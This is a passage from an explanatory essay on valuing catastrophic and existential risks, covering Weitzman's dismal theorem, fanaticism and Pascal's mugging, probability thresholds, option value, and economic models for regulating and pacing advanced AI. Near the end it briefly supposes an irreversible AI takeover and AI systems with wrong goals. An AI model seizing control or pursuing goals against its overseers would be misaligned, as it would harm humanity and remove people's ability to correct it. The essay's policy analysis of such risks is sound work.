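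Weitzman thinks a policymaker who can't decide between a fat and a thin tail should lean toward the fat one. In the toy case with six steps, if each version is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is 8.2, and 99% of it comes from the version with 4^−k. Weitzman compares this to one adviser saying you need fire insurance and another saying you don't. You wouldn't toss a coin, because wrongly going without insurance is much worse than wrongly buying it. The argument is sound if both versions deserve real credence, but it gives a great deal of influence to whoever proposes the fattest tail, so giving that tail a 50% chance needs some justification.

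### Adding a policy

The theorem gives the value of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption, but Nordhaus points out that it includes no policy that could provide one. Several economists add that even if the first unit is infinitely valuable, later ones may not be. Suppose there is a 1% chance that people in the future will have nothing and a 99% chance that they will live as we do. With η at 2, storing the first tiny amount for them is worth any sacrifice, but once they have a guaranteed minimum, adding more is worth much less. Without discounting, the best amount to store is about 13% of our consumption.

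Millner replies that no climate policy can guarantee anything to people in the future. It can only make extreme warming less likely, and may leave the tail too fat. Suppose that at high temperatures consumption falls as T^−γ, and that the probability density of warming falls as T^−g. Expected welfare is finite only if

g > 1 + γ × (η − 1)

A widely used climate model uses γ = 2, and a simple theory of how warming reinforces itself gives g = 2. With these values, the condition holds only if η is below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage estimate, where γ is about 6.7, η must be below 1.15. If a policy can raise g above the threshold, it makes an infinite expected loss finite, so it beats every policy that can't. If no policy can, the expected loss is infinite whatever the government does, and comparing expected losses can't rank the policies. Millner notes that an analyst could still look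 for the policy that performs best as the calculation includes more and more of the tail. If there is such a policy, it is the one that spends everything.

### A test on three climate models

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) looked for fat tails in three computer models that the US government had used to estimate the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide. They ran each model 100,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Any finite set of runs has a finite average, so they estimated the *tail index*, which measures how quickly very large results become rarer as their size increases. If the index is below 1, the true average is infinite. The toy case has an index of 0.6 with 4^−k and 1.3 with 20^−k.

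With η at 1 and pure time preference at 1% a year, the index was about 9 for the DICE model and 3.5 for PAGE, so both have well-defined averages. For FUND, it was about 0.6 with extra weight on losses in poor countries and almost exactly 1 without it. Raising time preference to 3% lifted FUND's index to about 3.5, because the worst damage comes late. Anthoff and Tol also examined 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. The index for these was about 1.2, too close to 1 to rule out an infinite average, and they call the evidence mixed.

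The models differ partly because of how their builders wrote them. DICE takes damage as a percentage of consumption, so some consumption always remains. FUND subtracts damage from consumption, which can reduce consumption to zero. PAGE also subtracts damage, but draws its uncertain inputs from distributions with fixed upper and lower limits. The test can therefore show only whether a model has a fat tail, not whether the world does. It also shows that discounting still matters, despite Weitzman's claim that fat tails could overshadow it.

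### What carries over to AI

Weitzman's statistical argument fits advanced AI poorly. It describes people who learn about a stable process from repeated observations, and there are no past cases of AI much more capable than humans that could be used to estimate the spread of outcomes. The more general point still applies to AI, because a short record without disasters can't show that disasters are extremely unlikely.

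The expected loss from human extinction can be infinite without a fat tail. If an analyst treats extinction as zero consumption and η is 1 or more, any nonzero chance of it makes the expected loss infinite. An asteroid, a pandemic and an AI system that could each cause extinction would then have the same infinite expected loss, even if their probabilities differed. Nordhaus feared that accepting the theorem would leave us in a "sea of anxiety" about such dangers. Weitzman answered that there are only about half a dozen serious candidates, and that each deserves its own rough estimate. Such estimates can rank the dangers only if the loss is finite.

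Extinction also puts an upper limit on the loss. People now alive can't lose more than their lives are worth to them, unless some outcomes are worse than death. Jones's value of life puts this limit at a λ of about 180, and Growiec and Prettner's model implies a much higher one.

The choice of the limit, λ, can determine whether the analyst favours the fraud unit or the safety tests. Suppose the tests lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, and the analyst counts only Americans, who consume about $56,000 a year each. The tests are worth $185 million if λ is 100, $330 million if it is 180 and $1.8 billion if it is 1,000. With λ at 100 or 180, the choice still depends on which estimate of fraud losses is right. If λ is above about 340, the tests are worth more than the $630 million in losses that the fraud unit prevents on the higher estimate. An analyst who includes future generations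 might well choose a λ that high, but that is a judgement about what to value and can't be settled with data on AI.

The limit also affects which safety measures look best, because different measures reduce different parts of the tail. Suppose the toy case with 4^−k describes disasters caused by AI, and a government can afford only one of three measures. Stricter testing would halve the chance of every disaster. Containment would make each step after the first 20 times less likely than the one before, instead of four times, but wouldn't prevent the first step. Backup supplies would prevent the losses at steps 1 and 2 but do nothing in a worse disaster.

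| Measure | Loss avoided if the cap is about 100 | Loss avoided if the cap is about 1,000 | Expected loss that remains with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter testing | 0.21 | 0.59 | Infinite |
| Containment | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Backup supplies | 0.34 | 0.34 | Infinite |

Backup supplies are the best choice with the lower cap and the worst with the higher one. With no cap, only containment leaves a finite loss. Stricter testing and backup supplies both leave an infinite loss, so their totals can't be used to rank them. Comparing them step by step shows that stricter testing is better, because it removes half of the loss at every step and the amount removed grows without limit, while backup supplies never remove more than 0.34 in total.

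The same approach shows which parts of the tail an analyst can ignore. Nordhaus notes that if no available policy can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes don't affect which policy to choose, even if they make the total loss infinite. An agency comparing AI measures should therefore ask which disasters each one would prevent, and repeat the comparison with several caps. If the ranking of the measures changes with the cap, the agency should publish the cap it chose and its reasons.

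## Very small probabilities of enormous losses

A cap keeps an expected loss finite, but the loss can still be large enough to outweigh everything else. Suppose an applicant asks the agency for $50 million for a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 100 billion billion future people. On average that saves 100 million lives, at 50 cents each, and the fraud unit can't match that. If the agency thinks one in a trillion is too generous, the applicant can claim a larger number of people.

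*Fanaticism* is the view that for any certain benefit, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite benefit so large that the small chance of it is better than the certain one. This follows from ranking options by expected value if value has no upper limit. A benefit with probability ε has a higher expected value than a certain benefit v if it is worth more than v ÷ ε. If every life counts equally, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving two million billion people is better than saving a million people for sure.

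### Pascal's mugging

The usual example is *Pascal's mugging*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger replies that even a 1-in-1,000 chance that he is honest would justify the deal if he promised 2,000 times the money. Whenever Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger raises the offer, until he is promising 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal then hands over the wallet. If it is worth one happy day to him, the deal is justified unless the chance that the mugger is honest is below 1 in a billion billion.

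Pascal could have answered that bigger promises are less believable. If each tenfold increase in the offer makes the mugger more than ten times less likely to pay, raising the offer lowers its expected value. This answer works well against muggers, who can name any number they like, but less well when the number comes from evidence. Estimates of how many people could live in the future, for example, depend partly on how long the Earth will stay habitable. A rule that automatically lowered the probability of any claim about vast numbers would also make us reject true claims.

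### Three unattractive options

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences. In its example, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He then offers a ticket for 100 years, with a probability another 0.1% lower, and so on.

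| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but anyone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways to respond:

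- *Recklessness* accepts the last ticket as better than the first. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- *Timidity* rejects at least one of the trades, however many years the devil offers and however little the probability falls.
- *Intransitivity* accepts that each ticket is better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about intransitivity, though they think their argument could reasonably make people take it more seriously. Its best-known drawback is that it can cost money. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the last, but the first ticket to the final one, would pay a small fee for every trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

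The same paradox arises for losses. A 99.9% chance of 10,000 deaths seems worse than 1,000 certain deaths, and a 99.8% chance of 100,000 deaths seems worse still. If we continue this way, a tiny chance of an astronomical number of deaths ends up worse than 1,000 certain ones. To stop the chain, a government has to hold at some step that a 0.1% fall in the probability matters more than any number of additional deaths. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even harder to defend for losses than for gains, because extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

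A blog post replying to them, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), recommends setting the theory aside when it gives absurd results, as people did for most of history. This is sensible advice for someone facing a mugger, but a public agency needs to know in advance when to set its theory aside. A rule for doing so, such as "stop calculating when the probability is below one in a million", is itself a form of timidity.

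### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers accept the reckless option. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) starts with a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. One would certainly save a life by providing bed nets against malaria. The other would fund speculative research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better, even though someone the bed nets would have saved will die and the research will almost certainly achieve nothing.

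Wilkinson admits that this is counterintuitive but doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000.

One of Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism is about scale. Suppose you reject fanaticism because you would rather save 1,000 people for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, however large. Would you also rather save one person for certain than take that chance? If not, your preference reverses when you multiply the numbers of people by 1,000, although the choice has the same structure. If so, and you say the same about any certain benefit, however small, there must be two almost identical probabilities where even the tiniest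 benefit at the higher probability is at least as good as any benefit at the lower one.

Another argument is that if there is an upper limit on how good the world's whole history can be, the value of saving a life today depends on past events nobody can change, because they affect how close history already is to that limit. An agency would then have to study how well the ancient Egyptians lived before it could decide whether to fund the safety tests.

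Wilkinson also has an argument against people who reject fanaticism but avoid that problem. Suppose they prefer saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving an enormous number, and would do so whatever had happened in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. Their uncertainty about how much good or bad that civilisation contained is large and fat-tailed. For a certain kind of fat tail, it is large enough for the argument if the middle half of the probability covers a range worth two million lives. If the number of lives they might save is large enough, the risky option then gives a better chance of reaching any given total of value, past and present combined, so even a very weak principle of rational choice favours it. But they also know that if they learned the truth about the Indus Valley, they would go back to the safe option whatever they found, which Wilkinson considers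 deeply irrational.

The argument is ingenious, but Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics have a similar problem. A fanatic can construct a gamble that is better, by their own standards, than every result it could have. The classic version gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite although every prize is finite. A fanatic who plays it will wish they could trade their prize for another play, whatever they win, and they know this before they play. Predictable regret is therefore not a good reason to prefer fanaticism.

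Fanatics also have trouble with infinity. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize beats any certain benefit, the same chance of an infinite prize must too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they spend nearly everything looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Even as their hopes fade, they keep looking, because they never become completely certain that it is impossible.

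People who aren't sure whether fanaticism is true may still have to act as fanatics. Some philosophers recommend treating uncertainty about moral theories like any other uncertainty, by weighting each theory by its probability. Beckstead and Thomas prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, anyone who does this and gives a fanatical theory any weight must act as a fanatic. They suggest that this may count against the recommendation. It also gives agencies a reason not to average over every moral theory somebody proposes.

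### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, and the French mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768. Bradley Monton, a modern defender of the idea, considers the threshold "subjective within reason", according to an online *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen.

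One difficulty is that the result depends on how the analyst groups outcomes. Suppose an AI disaster has a 1-in-5,000 chance. That is above Buffon's threshold, so it counts. If the analyst splits it into ten equally likely scenarios, such as a nerve agent on a subway or a failure of the power grid, each has a 1-in-50,000 chance and none counts. With enough detail, every possible future, good or bad, falls below the threshold.

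*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, proposes merging neighbouring outcomes until each group is likely enough to count. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more precise repair, *tail discounting*. The analyst orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the most extreme ones at each end, up to a chosen probability, except to break ties. The result then doesn't depend on how finely the analyst describes the outcomes. But a probability just below the threshold of creating 10^80 good lives is still no better than a probability just above it of creating one such life. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a large enough prize with a probability of 0.000011 still beats any certain benefit.

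Small risks can also add up unnoticed. If 1,000 AI systems each have an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of causing a disaster this year, a regulator who checks them one at a time against Buffon's threshold will ignore all of them, even though the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 5%.

If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, as in the Environmental Protection Agency's example, Buffon's threshold would treat each person's risk as zero. The group's risk would then also count as zero, even though the chance that at least one person dies is about 63%. *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* makes the general point that discounting person by person can give a different result from discounting for a whole population.

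Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that probability thresholds have no place in a theory of how people should decide. They argue that a threshold either tells people to ignore things they shouldn't, such as somebody's certain death, or is impossible for ordinary people with limited information to use. In a lottery that kills one of its million players, for example, a threshold could tell people to ignore each player's one-in-a-million risk even though somebody is sure to die.

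Agencies still need a way to avoid studying every remote danger. They can reasonably skip an analysis when it would take more staff time than it could plausibly be worth, as long as they apply this test to a whole class of risks together. Skipping the analysis doesn't imply that the risks should be valued at zero.

### Putting a limit on value

The other main way to avoid this problem is *bounded utility*, which limits how much any outcome, good or bad, can count. For example, an agency could count N deaths as N ÷ (N + 1 billion) of the worst possible loss.

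| Deaths | Share of the worst possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 50% |
| 4 billion | 80% |
| 8 billion | 89% |
| 8 trillion, including future people | 99.99% |

The mugger can no longer win by raising the number, but the agency has become almost indifferent to further large losses. Raising the deaths from 8 billion to 8 trillion makes the loss only about an eighth worse. To avoid the certain death of 4 billion people, the agency would also accept an 89% chance that all 8 billion people now alive will die, although this gamble kills 7.1 billion on average. Beckstead and Thomas warn that limiting how bad an outcome can be leads to this kind of extreme gambling.

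Replacing the 1 billion in the formula with 1 trillion makes these choices much more sensible, because each death among people now alive then counts almost equally. The strange results reappear only when trillions of future lives are at stake. With this limit, one certain death counts as about a trillionth of the worst possible loss, so a chance of catastrophe smaller than one in a trillion can never outweigh it. The agency has to choose the limit by judgement, as with Weitzman's λ.

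Bounded utility doesn't rule out all long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite exclude a conspiracy theory that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, the world's value is already close to the upper limit, and benefiting everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the past was terrible, helping even a few people adds more. A bounded theory can therefore rank an option that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, above one that helps everyone if it is false. Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), also finds that if the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in people's lives, bounded theories can recommend options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

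Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids most of this if it counts only people now living, because that limits the possible loss. For the 330 million people in the US, at $10 million each, the largest possible loss of life is $3,300 trillion. A $50 million measure can't pay for itself by saving lives unless it lowers the probability of that loss by at least 1 in 66 million. Up to that limit, each death counts equally. The limit disappears once the analysis includes an unlimited number of future people.

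### A likely danger and a small remedy

The applicant with the one-in-a-trillion project is plainly relying on fanaticism. It is less clear whether an agency that funds the safety tests is too. The tests' break-even probability of 1 in 2 million is well below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's.

But 1 in 2 million is Δp, the change in probability that the tests make, and the catastrophe itself may be much more likely. The median forecasts in the 2022 tournament, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, are far above the old thresholds. Tail discounting would therefore keep extinction in the calculation and count the tests' small effect in full. A rule that ignores small changes would exclude the tests, but also nearly everything that one person or small programme can do about a large problem.

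Voting is a familiar case of acting on a very small probability. Suppose a voter has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. The expected benefit of the vote is $30,000, which easily justifies a trip to the polling station. Few people would call this voter a fanatic. Somebody will certainly win, and the votes together decide who.

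Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) examines whether ignoring small probabilities undermines the case for protecting the far future. According to a summary of the paper, Kosonen concludes that it doesn't, partly because people acting together have a real chance of preventing extinction. On a conservative estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold for ignoring small probabilities but below Buffon's. Twenty separate grants of $50 million would achieve the same total reduction, but each would lower the risk by only 1 in 2 million, which is below both thresholds.

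A critic can object that nobody chooses what everyone does together. A donor with $2,000 controls only that money, and if small changes in probability don't matter, the donor's small change doesn't start to matter because other donors are making them too. This objection is fair for a private donor who accepts a threshold. It is weaker for a government, which chooses its whole safety programme before dividing it into grants. A government that judged each grant separately could reject every part of a programme that it would approve as a whole.

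A rough check is to imagine 1,000 similar measures. If together they would remove a noticeable part of the risk, Δp is small only because the measure is small. The safety tests pass this check if their Δp is 1 in 2 million. If each measure worked as well as the first, 1,000 of them would lower the risk by about 0.05 percentage points, which is about an eighth of the superforecasters' median. A thousand copies of the one-in-a-trillion project would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

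This test depends on the claimed Δp being accurate. Statisticians can estimate the chance that one vote decides an election from past results and polls, but nobody has comparable data on AI safety tests. A reduction in risk of 1 in 2 million is hard to distinguish from no change, or from a slight increase, which could happen if safety tests give developers false confidence. So the better objection to safety tests is that the evidence that they work is weak, and officials can improve that evidence without first settling the dispute about fanaticism.

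### Does counting future people demand too much?

Counting future people brings back the problem of enormous stakes, even if the catastrophe is fairly likely. Some longtermists, who give great weight to how the distant future goes, argue that far more people could live in the future than are alive today, that their lives would probably be good, and that a future with more good lives is better. Suppose a million billion people could live in the future and each life is valued at $10 million, without discounting. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million is then worth $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output.

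Shulman and Thornley think this reasoning would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, in practice as well as in theory. A government that followed it could pay scientists large salaries to stop working on technologies with even very small risks. It could build underground colonies whose residents live in permanent isolation and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and sport. Voters would soon remove such a government. Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments can't base their policies on the longtermist argument.

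"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes that governments spend up to roughly what citizens would pay for their own benefit, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, plus what they would pay out of moral concern for others. As a partial precedent, the US Department of Justice considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do when it assessed a rule on access to public buildings. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

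Shulman and Thornley expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme one, because the most effective measures are also worth funding for the sake of people alive now. That is plausible while governments spend so little, but they support it mainly with a few examples and a graph that isn't to scale. If the cheap measures work badly, the two policies could have very different results.

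A more basic reply is that present people's preferences don't measure what future people are owed. Suppose a country buries toxic waste that will leak in 300 years and kill 10,000 people. A safer container costs $1 billion, but the country's 330 million citizens would pay an average of $2 each for it, or $660 million, so it fails the cost-benefit test. If a moving documentary raises the average to $4, the container passes, although the danger to the future victims, who can't vote or pay, hasn't changed.

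Shulman and Thornley cite survey evidence to show that longtermist ideas could spread, but it supports this reply, because respondents' opinions changed too much with the question to be a good guide to people's obligations. Only 23% judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped humanity out. That share rose to 50% when respondents were prompted to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

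The waste example is easier than extinction in one respect, because the people the leak kills will exist and will have a complaint against those who buried the waste. If humanity dies out, future generations never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have a duty to possible people to bring them into existence. Someone who denies that there can be such a duty could still object to extinction because of the harm to the people who die in it.

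Shulman and Thornley could accept much of this, because their argument is mainly about what a democratic government can do. Willingness to pay may be a good limit on how much officials can take from citizens, even if it measures the loss poorly. An agency could therefore use it to set the budget and report the expected effect on future people separately, as a number of lives. Within that budget, a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving an astronomical number of people would still rank first if the agency compared only expected lives saved. So the agency would also have to ask whether 1,000 such projects would make a noticeable difference, and what evidence suggests that even one would work.

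## Irreversible choices and risks that affect one another

An agency that has no evidence about a safety measure today may have some next year. A simple expected-value calculation compares only acting now with never acting, so it leaves out the option of waiting for evidence and acting later. This omission matters most when a decision is hard to undo.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let an AI system run the electricity grid. The system has a 90% chance of working, which would bring $20 billion in benefits, including $2 billion in the first year. It has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would do $100 billion of damage, and once the grid operators scrap their old controls, they can't go back. The expected value of approval is 0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × $100 billion, or $8 billion, so a one-off calculation favours approving the system.

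Now suppose a year of study would reveal any flaw. If the government waits, it gives up the first year's benefits but approves only a sound system, so the expected value is 0.9 × $18 billion, or $16.2 billion. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until information arrives. Here it is $10 billion, the expected damage that the study lets the government avoid. The lost year costs $1.8 billion on average, so waiting is worth $8.2 billion more than approving immediately. Waiting would still be better if the study had only a one-in-five chance of detecting an existing flaw.

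Waiting is worthwhile only if the harm is hard to reverse and the government can learn something during the delay. If the operators could restore the old controls and limit the damage to $5 billion, approving the system now would be worth $17.5 billion, which is more than waiting would be worth. If the study had no chance of finding the flaw, the government would lose $1.8 billion by waiting.

### Adopting AI gradually

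In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors already using it can't switch back. Their example is schools, which may be unable to withdraw language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

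Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. In one numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster will ever come is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to about 3%.

A sector should switch once the extra output it gains this year exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss equals the chance of a disaster this year, times the chance of getting stuck (one half in the example), times the present value of what a stuck sector loses. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the least dangerous sectors switch first.

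If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The formula implies that this faster growth makes the first sectors switch sooner, in about year 9 instead of year 18, but the most dangerous ones switch later.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, under the model's assumptions, more capable AI does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also makes the damage grow faster. Second, when growth is faster, a year of output lost to delay is a much smaller share of the total value of present and future output. At a 4% discount rate, that total is 71 times this year's output if output grows at 2.6% forever, and 500 times if it grows at 3.8%.

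If the damage is smaller than the output the technology produces, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger just by waiting, however few sectors use the technology. They defend this on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. That is plausible for cloned-voice fraud, but less so for effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses AI, such as a gradual loss of skills. The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and the 20% is simply double the median answer to a survey question about existential risk.

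Private companies adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose a disaster in one sector would do damage worth four times the sector's output, and the companies would bear half of it. With the slower-growing technology, the tax that corrects their incentives starts at 71% of the sector's output and falls to about 12% after 40 years without a disaster. A tax at the same rate in every sector can't correct the order of adoption. Disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so they would still be among the first to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, and prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation in their model.

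### Testing on a few users first

If people learn about a technology mainly by using it, a regulator can let a small group use it first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage process. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must test it on a limited number of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

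A test can be worthwhile even when the expected harm from each user exceeds the benefit, because the first few testers teach the most. Suppose the chance of revealing the risks rises with the square root of the number of testers and reaches 100% at 10,000. The first 100 testers then give a 10% chance of revealing them, and the next 100 add only about 4 percentage points.

Economists usually prefer to tax harm and leave the decision to the company. That works here if developers and the regulator agree about the risks, but Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic. Suppose a system would earn $50 million and society sees a 10% chance that it does $1 billion of damage. A developer who thinks the chance is 1% expects to pay $10 million in damages, so it releases the system. The regulator could charge for the expected damage in advance, but an optimistic developer also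 expects tests to go well, so it would test on too many people. To correct for that, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are. The two-stage rule doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs.

Financial regulators have used similar trials since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected users before any wider release.

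These trials are much better at finding common harms than rare ones. If a fault harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 10,000 people is almost certain to reveal it. If one user in 100 million would use the system to start an epidemic, the same trial has a 1-in-10,000 chance of including such a person, but a release to 500 million people would reach about five such people. Developers can hire experts to look for such failures, which helps if the experts think of the right ones.

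The scheme also works only if the regulator can withdraw the system. If a release is irreversible, the model gives the second stage no weight, so a test provides no useful information. That would apply to an AI system that somebody has copied onto thousands of private computers. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible as well, so developers would have to get the system's goals right beforehand. They find that if nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, a planner acting for humanity might prefer not to build such AI.

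### What delay costs

Waiting sometimes does irreversible harm too, because people die before a cure arrives. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much risk such benefits could justify. In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of human extinction. People should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this case. That value is about 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer. If relative risk aversion (η) is 2, it reaches 10 after four and a half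 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the cumulative risk of extinction is 4%. If η is 1, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the cumulative risk reaches one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below today's value of a year of life, so people shouldn't use the AI at all.

A second version replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the start and lets AI extend lives. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and 1% of people die each year. In the middle column, AI also halves the death rate.

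| Relative risk aversion (η) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When η is 2 or 3, halving the death rate justifies taking far more risk than infinite wealth does, because a longer life directly offsets some of the risk of a shorter one.

Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls, because extinction would prevent more generations from living. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all those generations would live longer. This result assumes that longer lives for future people are as valuable as the existence of more people. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year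 and AI doubles their lifespans, Jones calculates that a planner who only adds up welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange for the longer lives. Many people would take this as a reason not to plan that way.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, and mentions only at the end that it may be best to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. The middle column can still be used to estimate roughly how many lives would be lost by waiting. If AI would cut yearly deaths from 1% of the population to 0.5%, each year of delay would mean about 40 million more deaths worldwide. If we count only deaths among people now alive, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points. At the AI experts' median forecast of 3% from the 2022 tournament, the delay would have to remove more than a sixth of the risk. At the superforecasters'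 0.38%, a year's delay would lose more lives than it could save. The threshold is lower if we count years of life, because most of the people AI would save are old, and lower again if we count future generations. It is higher if we include lost income.

Poorer people have more reason to object to delay. In Jones's formula with η at 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to an average American, but only 2.5 years of their own consumption to someone who consumes half as much. The poorer person would therefore accept a larger risk for the same growth.

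### The proposals to pace frontier AI

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The law would also pace the development of the most advanced systems and limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. Under that limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and it has delayed pretraining, the first large phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay's main aims were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial"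 in a race where the leading US companies are a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect of these measures with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

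The last column of the table uses the rough estimate above of the harm from delay. It assumes that AI would halve the death rate and that each measure delays the medical benefits and the capabilities by the same amount of time.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay | Fall in extinction risk that would offset the lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | About 1 in 30,000 |
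| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 1 in 2,600 |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new frontier model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Between 1 in 690 and 1 in 480 |

If the six-week delay postpones AI's dangers by only a few days, it probably postpones most of the benefits by only a few days too. So critics who dismiss the delay as too short can't also argue that the public loses much from it, though Anthropic may lose a good deal of business.

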